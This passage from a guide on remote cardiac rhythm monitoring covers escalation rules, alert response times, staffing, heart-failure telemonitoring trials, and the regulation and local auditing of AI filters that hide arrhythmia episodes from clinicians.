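Another option is for readers to record the rhythm and its urgency from an unlabelled strip before they see the software's answer. A second reader would then settle any disagreement. Researchers already use similar methods to create reference labels. Van Krimpen and colleagues, for example, had two experts label each episode separately and a third resolve disagreements.

Reading a strip before seeing the software's label takes longer, so a service might reserve it for VT, long pauses and heart block, where a wrong answer does the most harm. It is less useful in alert review because the reader already knows that the software selected the strip. It also can't catch arrhythmias that the software suppressed.

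For those, a service needs random review of suppressed cases. If staff open a folder labelled "normal according to software", they will expect to find nothing and may read quickly. The service can mix suppressed strips into the ordinary queue without their labels, so that reviewers cannot tell which ones the software dismissed. At ten suppressed strips a day, the service would complete the 3,000-case audit described earlier in ten months.

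Mixing suppressed strips into the review queue for audit works only if they look like the rest of the queue. If every alert has a coloured marker or a probability score and the audit strips do not, reviewers will soon learn to recognise the audit strips. The service also has to treat any arrhythmia found in an audit strip as a real patient's result, with the same deadline as an ordinary alert.

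## Writing escalation rules and response times

An escalation rule states in writing who must respond to an alert at each severity level, what they must do, and by when. Without one, the response to a patient who has ventricular tachycardia at 3 a.m. depends on who next opens the alert list and how urgent that person thinks the alert is.

### What a rule must contain

Watanabe and colleagues advise clinics to agree in advance on alert types and thresholds, working hours, times for reviewing data, and how staff report to the responsible physician. They also recommend putting one person in charge of alerts. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* (Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria for contacting patients and passing cases on. Neither list covers what staff should do if the patient does not answer the phone.

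The example below fills that gap. It is for a patch service with staff at all hours, and the times are illustrative.

| Part of the rule | Example for VT of ten seconds or more |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The software or a technician labels the strip as VT at 120 beats a minute or more |
| Responsible person | The technician named on the rota; the shift leader takes over if nobody has opened the strip after ten minutes |
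| Deadline | Staff open the strip within 15 minutes of its arrival and call the patient within 30 |
| Reaching the patient | Staff phone a number that they tested when they fitted the patch, and ask about fainting, chest pain and breathlessness |
| No answer | Staff call again after five minutes, then call the emergency contact, then the on-call doctor, who decides whether to send an ambulance |
| Nights and weekends | The deadlines stay the same, and an on-call cardiologist replaces the clinic that ordered the test |
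| Closing record | The times of the event, arrival, review and contact, the decision, and the name of the clinician who accepted the case |

The rota needs to name someone for every hour the service promises to cover. *Remote Monitoring* describes a clinic in Rovereto, Italy, where nurses handle the alerts and a doctor is available for two hours every afternoon to deal with significant problems. For a serious alert at nine in the morning, the nurses would need someone else to contact. In a Polish children's programme, one physician evaluated every alert. In a letter about that programme, *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, Awan and Raza (2026) argue that larger programmes need backup cover.

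A case should stay open until a named clinician accepts it. Sending an email or leaving a voicemail should not close the case, because the sender cannot tell whether anyone has acted on the message.

### Red and yellow alerts

Clinics that follow implanted devices often divide alerts into red and yellow. The main guidance is the *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023), led by the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart-rhythm specialists. It defines a red alert as a critical one that could mean the patient is without treatment from the device. A yellow alert is less critical but still needs review.

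The table combines examples from Ferrick and colleagues and from Calvanese and colleagues.

| Alert | Level | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Low pacemaker battery | Red | Check the device more often and schedule a replacement |
| Pacemaker reset to its safety mode | Red | See the patient and check the device in person |
| Noise that suggests a broken lead | Red | See the patient, look for outside interference and consider a new lead |
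| More than two shocks from a defibrillator | Red | Call the patient in for rapid assessment |
| Lead impedance (electrical resistance) out of range | Red or yellow | See the patient and check the lead |
| Gradual rise in the energy needed to pace the heart | Yellow | Bring the next visit forward if necessary |

The two sources differ on some of these, including shocks. Calvanese and colleagues list any shock as red, while Ferrick and colleagues list only more than two shocks as red, because the alert does not show whether a shock worked. Manufacturers also assign the colours differently, so a clinic that monitors devices from several brands needs its own list. That list can be short. Varma reports that a core set of high-priority defibrillator alerts produced about one alert per patient per year.

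This definition of red works poorly for devices that only record. An ICM gives no treatment, so a ten-second pause cannot mean that treatment has been lost, but it may still be the most urgent finding of the week. Services that use ICMs or patches should define red by the rhythm and the patient. Long pauses, complete heart block and sustained VT would then be red, and a first episode of AF in a stable patient who takes no blood thinner would be yellow.

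### Standards for response times and staffing

Ferrick and colleagues consider it reasonable for clinics to review and react to high-priority alerts within one business day, starting with red alerts. This is their second-strongest grade of recommendation, and it rests on expert opinion. They found no direct comparison of patients' outcomes at different reaction times. The Japanese statement by Watanabe and colleagues, published in September 2026, draws on the consensus but allows two days, not counting days when the clinic is closed.

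Both standards permit long delays. If a red alert arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a clinic meets the first standard by dealing with it before 5 p.m. on Monday, 71 hours later. Under the Japanese standard, it has until 5 p.m. on Tuesday, or 95 hours. A public holiday adds another day.

The staffing minimum mentioned earlier, three full-time staff per 1,000 patients, also comes from Ferrick and colleagues and includes administrative staff. They started from measured times for reviewing transmissions and seeing patients in clinic, which came to 1.34 full-time staff in Europe and 1.61 in the United States. About 16% of the patients in that calculation had ICMs. With 30%, the requirement rose to 2.3, which they then increased to three to allow for other tasks, staff absences and possible weekend work.

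Three staff may therefore be too few for a service that follows mainly ICMs. The American estimate was 9.3 hours per ICM patient per year, so 1,000 patients would need 9,300 hours, or about four and a half people working 40 hours every week of the year. The Australian trial described earlier measured only about half an hour of clinician time per patient, so a service should time its own work before basing its hiring on either figure.

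*Strategies to enhance remote monitoring adherence among patients* compares American veterans' facilities by how well their patients kept up with monitoring. High-performing facilities reported an average of 5.5 full-time staff per 1,000 patients, compared with 1.9 at suboptimal ones. Only about two dozen facilities responded, and better-funded hospitals may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra staff helped.

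Many clinicians do not know the consensus exists. In *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, an international survey, 302 of 428 respondents (71%) had heard of it. Respondents who had not heard of it worked in smaller clinics on average.

### A time budget for one ventricular tachycardia

The table shows how three services handle the woman's 20 seconds of VT at 3 a.m. In the first, she wears a transmitting patch and technicians work around the clock. In the other two, she has an ICM that transmits at 2 a.m. every day, and her clinic checks alerts at 9 a.m. on weekdays.

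| Step | Patch, staff at all hours | ICM, VT on a Tuesday | ICM, VT on a Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Transmission | 4 minutes | 23 hours | 23 hours |
| Queue | 36 minutes | 7 hours | 55 hours |
| Review | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Calls to the doctor and patient | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 1 hour 8 minutes | About 30 hours | About 78 hours |

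The figures are partly invented. The first four steps for the patch add up to 53 minutes, iRhythm's median for the Zio AT, but how that time is split among them is a guess. Ferrick and colleagues report that implanted devices with automatic transmission often send data once a day, and that staff take an average of 11.5 to 13.6 minutes to review a transmission, depending on the clinic's software.

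Both ICM examples meet the one-business-day standard because it covers only the time after the alert arrives. Software that halved the review time would save only six minutes in each column. In the last column, opening the clinic on Saturday would save 48 hours, and immediate transmission would save 72 hours because staff would see Friday's episode at nine that same morning.

While staff are at work, ranking software can shorten the wait for review of a ventricular tachycardia (VT) alert by moving it ahead of less urgent ones. It cannot shorten the wait overnight or at weekends unless it can also contact someone who is off duty.

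### Which rhythms a service can act on in time

| Event | How soon serious harm can follow | Patch service that calls in about an hour | ICM with a weekday clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation or continuing asystole | Minutes | Too late | Too late |
| VT that continues | Seconds to hours | In time only if the patient tolerates it | Usually too late |
| A run of VT or a long pause that has ended | At the next episode, which nobody can time | Often in time | Sometimes in time |
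| Complete heart block in a stable patient | Unpredictable, so it needs same-day care | Usually in time | Often too late |
| New AF without symptoms | Usually weeks or longer | In time | In time |

The woman's VT had stopped long before anyone could call her. Staff call her to find out how she is and to have a doctor assess her before another run, which may last longer. If a defibrillator has already treated the VT, staff need to find out why it fired and whether it worked.

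In their consensus statement, Ferrick and colleagues give their strongest grade to telling patients and carers that automatic alerts do not replace an emergency service. A patient who believes that someone is watching may wait for a call instead of phoning for an ambulance. Patients also cannot assume they are well because the clinic has not called, since the device may be offline. Ferrick and colleagues cite research in which up to half of patients never activated their transmitters.

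The warning has to be easy to understand. According to Ferrick and colleagues, one study found that 95% of education materials about defibrillators exceeded the recommended reading level. A service could write: "Nobody watches your heart all the time. If you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe, call an ambulance." Patients who have an ICM because of fainting also need to mark the recording straight after an episode, so that doctors can match the symptom to the rhythm.

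Some patients cannot follow this advice alone. Awan and Raza describe an adolescent with an intellectual disability whose defibrillator shocked him out of ventricular fibrillation without him or his family realising. Remote monitoring revealed the event. For such patients, the clinic needs to give the carer the instructions and have the carer's number.

### Whether the response changes outcomes

Trials of home monitoring in heart failure are the closest available test of whether the response matters. Two American trials found no benefit. Tele-HF (Chaudhry et al., 2010) asked patients to report their symptoms and weight to an automated telephone system every day, and BEAT-HF (Ong et al., 2016) combined electronic monitoring with coaching calls from nurses. The German trial TIM-HF2 (Koehler et al., 2018) sent readings to a centre where physicians were available day and night, and fewer of the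 monitored patients died than of those receiving usual care.

| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 1,653 | 1,437 | 1,571 |
| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Recent | Just ending | Within the past year |
| Daily data | Symptoms and weight | Symptoms, weight, blood pressure and heart rate | Weight, blood pressure, ECG, blood oxygen and self-rated health |
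| Who responded | The patients' own clinicians | Nurses at a central service | Physicians and nurses at all hours |
| Follow-up | 180 days | 180 days | About a year |
| Result, monitoring against usual care | Readmission or death: 52.3% against 51.5% | Readmission: 50.8% against 49.2% | Deaths per 100 patient-years: 7.9 against 11.3 |

In TIM-HF2, the death rate was about 30% lower with monitoring (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 50%. Death was a secondary outcome. The main outcome, the share of days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, was 4.9% with monitoring and 6.6% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

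Round-the-clock physicians may explain the better result, but the table shows several other differences. TIM-HF2 collected more kinds of data, and many of its patients had been out of hospital for longer. It also excluded people with major depression, who may find daily measurements harder to keep up. Nearly all its patients sent data on at least 70% of days. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitored group never used the system, and by the last week only 55% were calling in at least three times a week, which left staff with fewer readings to respond to.

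TIM-HF, an earlier trial by Koehler's group, is stronger evidence that round-the-clock cover is not enough by itself to reduce deaths. The trial, published in 2011, also gave patients access to physicians at all hours, but it found almost no difference in deaths among 710 people with stable heart failure. The choice of patients probably mattered too.

Round-the-clock alert coverage may not always be necessary. The Italian EVOLVO trial tested remote monitoring in 200 people with heart failure and defibrillators. Its protocol, *Design of the evolution of management strategies of heart failure patients*, let clinics restrict alert notifications to business hours, though it encouraged them to check for transmissions daily. Watanabe and colleagues report that emergency visits were still 35% lower with remote monitoring.

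The OPTILINK trial provides more direct but weaker evidence about responding to alerts. Its implants sent an alert when electrical measurements suggested fluid in the chest. Overall, the alerts did not significantly reduce deaths or cardiovascular hospital stays. Calvanese and colleagues cite a later analysis in which patients whose clinics contacted them appropriately after an alert had a hazard ratio of 0.61 for cardiovascular death or a first hospital stay (95% interval 0.39 to 0.95). They take this as evidence that monitoring helps only when staff respond. But appropriate contact was not randomised, and patients who answer the phone and clinics that follow the protocol may do better for other reasons.

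A convincing test would give every patient the same device and randomise clinics to different response times. Arrhythmias would also need to be studied separately from heart failure, because heart failure usually worsens over days, and a response fast enough for fluid retention can be far too slow for ventricular tachycardia.

### Practice in Australia and New Zealand

Sheahen, O'hagan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 clinics in the two countries for *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. Of the 40 that said how often they reviewed alerts, 33 did so every weekday, six did so every day of the week, and one did so when staff were available. None of the 21 Australian public clinics that answered covered weekends. Clinics estimated that remote monitoring took up 30% of their workload on average, but they did not time the work.

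Cardiac physiologists (specialist heart technicians) reviewed alerts in 38 of 42 clinics, and only five clinics said that manufacturers' representatives did so. But industry sources told the researchers that manufacturers supported more than 40% of remotely monitored patients and watched alerts all year round. Few private clinics answered the survey, which may explain part of the gap. "Support" might also mean different things in the two accounts. Either way, a clinic and a manufacturer could each assume that the other is watching alerts at the weekend. Ferrick and colleagues say that manufacturers should not triage data for clinics. Where they do, the escalation rule has to state who calls the patient.

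The same group interviewed 16 patients, 10 cardiologists, and 9 physiologists and nurses in New South Wales for *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Device* (Sheahen, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2025). Physiologists said staff shortages could delay their handling of alerts, and some cardiologists said they had no capacity to review them. Staff also disagreed about how to manage the same alert and what to tell the cardiologist. Physiologists and cardiologists both wanted clearer guidance, and cardiologists asked for a national consensus. Some clinics had already written their own protocols and reported fewer unnecessary alerts. Patients said they had left hospital with a poor understanding of the monitoring service, which makes the warning about emergencies more important.

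These interviews show where staff think the service fails. They cannot show how often an alert waits too long, because nobody measured the waits.

### Publishing alert-to-review times

Awan and Raza want reports on children's monitoring programmes to include the median times from alert to review, to family contact and to treatment. They also ask for the numbers of red, yellow and false alerts and of lost connections. Their letter contains no data, but the proposal would suit adult services equally well. In *Economic Evaluations of Algorithm-Enabled Remote Monitoring of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, Daghash, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten economic evaluations of heart-failure monitoring and found that the response to alerts varied widely and that few studies reported alert burden.

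Separate times for each stage of a response are useful because a single total hides the cause of a delay. Watanabe and colleagues report that remote monitoring cut the median time from an event to a clinical decision from 22 days to 4.6 in the CONNECT trial of 1,997 people with defibrillators. A clinic cannot tell from that figure whether the remaining 4.6 days went on transmission, waiting for review or reaching a decision.

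Medians also don't show the longest waits. Suppose a clinic receives 100 red alerts in a year. Staff open 80 of them within two hours, but the other 20 arrive at weekends and wait 50 hours. The median is at most two hours, and the clinic meets the one-business-day standard every time. The 90th percentile, the time within which staff open 90% of alerts, is 50 hours. A service should publish both figures in clock hours, separately for each severity level, and include unopened alerts in the count. It should also report the time from the heart event to contact with the patient, because alert-to-review time would leave out the 23 hours that the record of the woman's VT stayed in her implant.

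## Approving the system and auditing it in use

Response times cover only the alerts that staff receive, so a service also has to know whether its software still passes on the right ones. Regulators assess a product before its maker can sell it, mostly on stored recordings. They do not assess how a particular clinic sets it up, how well it works on that clinic's patients, or how the next update changes it.

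### The American arrhythmia-detector class

Section 870.1025 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Cardiovascular Diagnostic Devices*, 2011) defines an arrhythmia detector and alarm as a device that monitors an ECG and produces a visible or audible signal when an arrhythmia occurs. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.1025*, an index of FDA data, shows that this class includes ICMs and outpatient telemetry.

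The FDA places these products in class II, its middle tier of risk. To sell a new one, a company usually needs a 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The company does not have to show that the product improves patient outcomes. Since each version can be the predicate for the next, small losses of accuracy could in principle add up over several generations.

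The FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003) is the special guidance for this class. It lists misclassified arrhythmias and delayed responses to life-threatening ones among the risks. It recommends testing the algorithm on at least two databases, with at least three cardiologists labelling the rhythms, and forbids testing on the recordings used to develop it. Companies may use simulated recordings for arrhythmias too rare to collect. Most products do not need a clinical study. A footnote warns that remote and wireless systems may bring other risks and invites companies to discuss them with the agency. The Zio AT's transmission limit was such a risk, and testing an algorithm on stored recordings would not have revealed it.

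Ambulatory recorders are usually tested under the standard IEC 60601-2-47, and the FDA summary for the Zio AT lists the 2012 edition. The company runs its algorithm on public recordings that experts have labelled beat by beat. A program then compares the algorithm's labels with the experts', counting two labels as a match when they fall within 150 milliseconds of each other, and calculates sensitivity and positive predictive value.

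A related American standard, EC57, uses the same kind of comparison. The four EC57 databases that Implicity used for its ILR ECG Analyzer contain 178 recordings, or about 83 hours of signal, none of it from an ICM. A good result shows that the algorithm can analyze an ordinary ECG, which is necessary but far from enough.

Problems often appear soon after authorisation. Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), cites researchers who linked 60 AI devices of all kinds to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A service should therefore audit most heavily in the first year.

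### What the FDA checked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, the FDA cleared version 2 of the ILR ECG Analyzer, which reads episodes from Abbott, Biotronik, Boston Scientific and Medtronic ICMs. Its predicate was version 1, which the agency had cleared in November 2021 for Medtronic devices only.

The FDA cleared the analyzer as a "programmable diagnostic computer" under section 870.1425, not in the arrhythmia-detector class, and its instructions exclude use in alarm devices. Its official role is advisory: it labels each episode for a professional to view. Yet in Implicity's announcement of the clearance, the chief executive describes AI that filters out noise "before it reaches clinical teams". The monitoring platform and the clinic's settings determine whether an episode labelled normal stays in the queue or is hidden, so the clinic has to treat hiding episodes as its own decision.

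Implicity tested version 2 on the 2,659 episodes described earlier, which came from 70 centres that had supplied no development data. It set the pass marks after Crespin and colleagues' trial of version 1. The lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to reach its pass mark.

| | ICMs with the manufacturer's AI | Pass mark | ICMs without it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arrhythmias kept | 98.3% (94.9–99.4) | 92% | 94.3% (92.4–95.7) | 92% |
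| False detections labelled normal | 61.6% (54.1–69.2) | 50% | 75.6% (72.8–78.1) | 72% |
| Unreadable episodes kept | 87.8% (81.7–92.4) | 65% | 73.3% (68.8–77.4) | 65% |

The separate centres make this a better test than many, and the analyzer passed every part. But for ICMs without the manufacturer's AI, it exceeded the sensitivity threshold by only 0.4 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, it missed about 43 of some 750 arrhythmias. The summary does not break down sensitivity by arrhythmia, so a buyer cannot tell whether those 43 were brief AF episodes or long pauses.

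The last row matters because version 2 has only two labels, one for "normal rhythm or no sustained arrhythmia" and one for both suspected abnormalities and artefact. The software therefore labels an unreadable episode as normal if it fails to recognise it. This happened to roughly 130 of the 570 unreadable episodes, and the rhythm in those episodes is unknown.

These figures also give a more realistic idea of the work saved than Implicity's advertised reduction of up to 76% in false positives. If the unreadable episodes are the ones its experts could not settle, as the totals suggest, the analyzer removes about 42% of all episodes from ICMs without the manufacturer's AI and 25% from those with it. In the second group, about 48% of the remaining episodes are clearly meaningful, below even the rough 60% calculated earlier, because the analyzer removes unreadable episodes less often than clearly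 false ones.

The evidence for individual manufacturers is weaker, because only their point estimates had to reach the pass marks, with no allowance for chance. The analyzer kept all real arrhythmias from Boston Scientific devices with AI, but the published percentages imply fewer than 20 such arrhythmias. Sex was unknown for 48% of patients, which limits comparison between men and women.

Version 2 may be less sensitive than version 1 on some devices. Version 1 kept 98.6% of abnormal episodes from older Medtronic ICMs in the Crespin study, while version 2 kept 93.1% from Medtronic ICMs without AI. The episodes and the experts' criteria differed, so this does not prove a decline. Testing both versions on the same episodes would show whether sensitivity fell, but the FDA summary gives no such results.

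### When the software changes

An American manufacturer makes the initial judgement on whether a change needs a new clearance. A change needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use. Retraining a classifier to reject more episodes would normally need clearance, while a repair that only restores the specified behaviour normally would not. Under the FDA's clearance letters, manufacturers must review, approve and document changes either way.

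Since the end of 2022, American law has also let companies agree changes with the FDA in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the expected changes, the tests each must pass and the risks each might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those changes without another application. The summary for the ILR ECG Analyzer mentions no such plan. If a product has one, the service should ask to see it and require notice of each release, because the software can change substantially under a single clearance.

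An update can also reach patients who received their implants years ago. In May 2024, Medtronic added AI filtering to all relevant Reveal LINQ monitors in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, as Cardiovascular Business reported in *Medtronic adds new AI models to its insertable cardiac monitors*. Clinics that had already chosen the monitor received a filter they had never tested.

### European rules

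The EU's Medical Device Regulation places most software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence of its performance after sale. Some older products remain on the market under the previous directive during a transition period. In April 2026, Implicity listed the ILR ECG Analyzer as a class I device under that directive, a class in which manufacturers generally certify their own software. A European clinic should ask which version it is buying and who assessed it.

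The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside assessment. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals that use the system must assign this oversight to competent staff.

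These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the new date for AI covered by product-safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the European Commission may limit the Act's application where sector laws already contain equivalent requirements for AI, so the details for medical devices could still change.

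If a triage system hides some episodes from clinicians, effective oversight requires access to those episodes and a routine for reading some of them, because clinicians cannot overrule labels they have not seen.

### One month's audit

Suppose a service receives 8,000 episodes a month from ICMs with the manufacturer's AI. If its episodes resemble those in Implicity's test, the analyzer will label about 2,000 of them normal, and the service will hide them all, including about 50 (2.5%) that are real arrhythmias.

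Each month, staff draw 200 hidden episodes at random and mix them into the ordinary queue as described earlier. Two people read each episode, which takes about 13 hours in total at two minutes per reading.

In March, they find six real arrhythmias. Six in 200 is 3%, which suggests about 60 among all 2,000 hidden episodes, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 128. Clinicians confirmed 2,870 real arrhythmias among the episodes the filter kept that month. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore

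2,870 ÷ (2,870 + 60) = 98.0%.

Staff expected five misses and found six, so they have no reason to suspect a change.

The service also needs to decide in advance how many misses should raise an alarm. Setting the number too low causes frequent false alarms, while setting it too high delays the discovery of a real problem. The table assumes that 2.5% of hidden episodes are usually real arrhythmias and that this share doubles to 5%.

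| Episodes read per month | Misses normally expected | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of noticing the doubling in the first month | Months until the chance of noticing reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 4 | 3.6% | 24% | 9 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 | 3.0% | 55% | 3 |
| 400 | 10 | 17 | 2.5% | 79% | 2 |

With 200 readings a month, the service would probably notice the change within three months, by which time the filter would have hidden about 150 more real arrhythmias than usual. With 50 readings a month, noticing it could take nine months. These calculations treat episodes as independent, so staff should check whether several misses came from one patient before concluding that the filter has changed.

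Random sampling is much too slow to detect an increase in missed cases of the rarest and most dangerous rhythms. If two of the 50 arrhythmias hidden each month are sustained VT, complete heart block or long pauses, a monthly sample of 200 will contain one about every five months. If that number doubled to four a month and the alarm level were two in one sample, it would take about three years to reach a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

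The service can shorten this by having staff read every hidden episode that the implant labelled as VT or a long pause, as well as the random sample. The filter does not erase these labels. If this review catches all the dangerous episodes, an alarm level of six a month would cut the three years to about ten months. More importantly, staff would find each patient's arrhythmia while they could still act on it. They should investigate every such miss without waiting for a count to build up.

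### Working back from admissions and deaths

A second check starts with patients who came to harm. Each month, the service lists monitored patients who died, went to hospital with fainting, stroke, cardiac arrest or worsening heart failure, or unexpectedly needed a pacemaker or defibrillator. For each patient, someone reviews everything the device stored and sent during the previous weeks, including the hidden episodes, to find the stage at which any warning was lost. Staff should read the implant's memory before new episodes overwrite the old ones.

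The work is manageable. Helsinki's clinic, for example, would have reviewed about 14 deaths a month. This check can find rare failures that a random sample would miss, and events that the implant recorded but never transmitted. It cannot find a miss that has not yet caused recognised harm, and patients treated at another hospital may not appear on the list. An arrhythmia in the record does not prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the admission or death.

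### Alert rates and updates

Staff should also track alerts per 100 patients and the share of episodes the system hides, separately for each device model and software version, because opposite changes in two device models can cancel out in a total. The service should also compare these figures by age, sex and reason for monitoring. A difference between groups is a reason to read more of their hidden episodes, but it is not evidence of a fault, because true arrhythmia rates also differ between groups.

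Before each update goes live, the service should run the old and new versions on the same library of local episodes labelled by experts. A library of 500 real arrhythmias and 500 false detections would be enough to reveal a large change, and staff need to review again only the episodes where the two versions disagree. Two versions that each miss ten arrhythmias have the same sensitivity, but the new one might miss three episodes of VT that the old one caught, which would be a serious loss. Clinics often cannot run a supplier's software themselves, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to run this test.

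The test should cover the form of the output as well as its accuracy. Version 1 of the ILR ECG Analyzer named the type of arrhythmia, such as asystole or VT, but version 2 does not. An escalation rule that sent every episode labelled "VT" to the on-call doctor would stop working after the update, even if the new version detected every episode.

A service needs written triggers for switching the filter off, because staff who benefit from a shorter queue may be reluctant to do it. The numbers below are illustrative and fit the 200-episode audit.

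| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One hidden episode of sustained VT, complete heart block or a long pause | Show every episode of that type from that device model, starting the same day, until someone has explained the miss |
| Ten or more misses in the monthly sample | Read another 200 within a week, and switch the filter off if the two samples contain 17 or more misses |
| An unexplained change of a quarter in the share of episodes hidden for one model | Read 100 hidden episodes from that model |
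| An update that the service has not tested | Let the software label episodes but hide none |

Switching the filter off would return 2,000 episodes a month to the queue, or about 67 hours of reading at two minutes each. If the service has not planned for those hours, the extra false alerts could delay review of the real ones. Staff would also have to review the episodes the filter had hidden since the last satisfactory audit, starting with those the implant had labelled as VT or pauses.

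### Why incident reports undercount misses

Reports to regulators cannot replace these checks. Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted LINQ monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. The company told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data and declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

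Neither the 16 AI failures described in the reports nor the one found in Medtronic's review establishes how often the AI failed in use. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, cannot establish blame by themselves and sometimes describe the same incident twice.

Based on the company's figures, most misses probably never lead to a report. Medtronic (2023) announced that its filter preserved 99% of true AF alerts in data from 16,301 patients with a LINQ II. If those patients sent an average of one true AF alert each per year, the filter would suppress about 163 a year. Many would be harmless repeats of known AF, but the total is ten times the number of reports that Reuters found.

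A missed episode gets reported only if someone discovers it, which is unlikely when the filter has hidden the episode and the ICM has kept no full recording. When a patient with an ICM has a stroke, the hospital may have no reason to connect it with an AF episode that software dismissed two months earlier. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody.

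When someone reports a suspected problem with a device, the manufacturer usually investigates its own product. KFF Health News examined more than 4,500 reports about a heart pump and found that its maker had identified no problem with the device or its use in nearly 90% of them. Those findings may have been correct, but outsiders can do little to check them using the public record.

The records can be incomplete. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study of summary reports, in which manufacturers combine several events. In 11% of these, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. The study covered medical devices in general. This error may affect arrhythmia detectors less, because the FDA's *Product Classification* entry lists them as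 ineligible for summary malfunction reporting, although Kenner reports that the agency has granted exemptions it never made public.

Even a complete set of reports would not give a miss rate, because the FDA's database does not record how many real arrhythmias the monitors handled. A service that finds a miss in its audit should still report it, with the device model, the software version and the strip, so that other clinics can look for the same error in their own hidden episodes.
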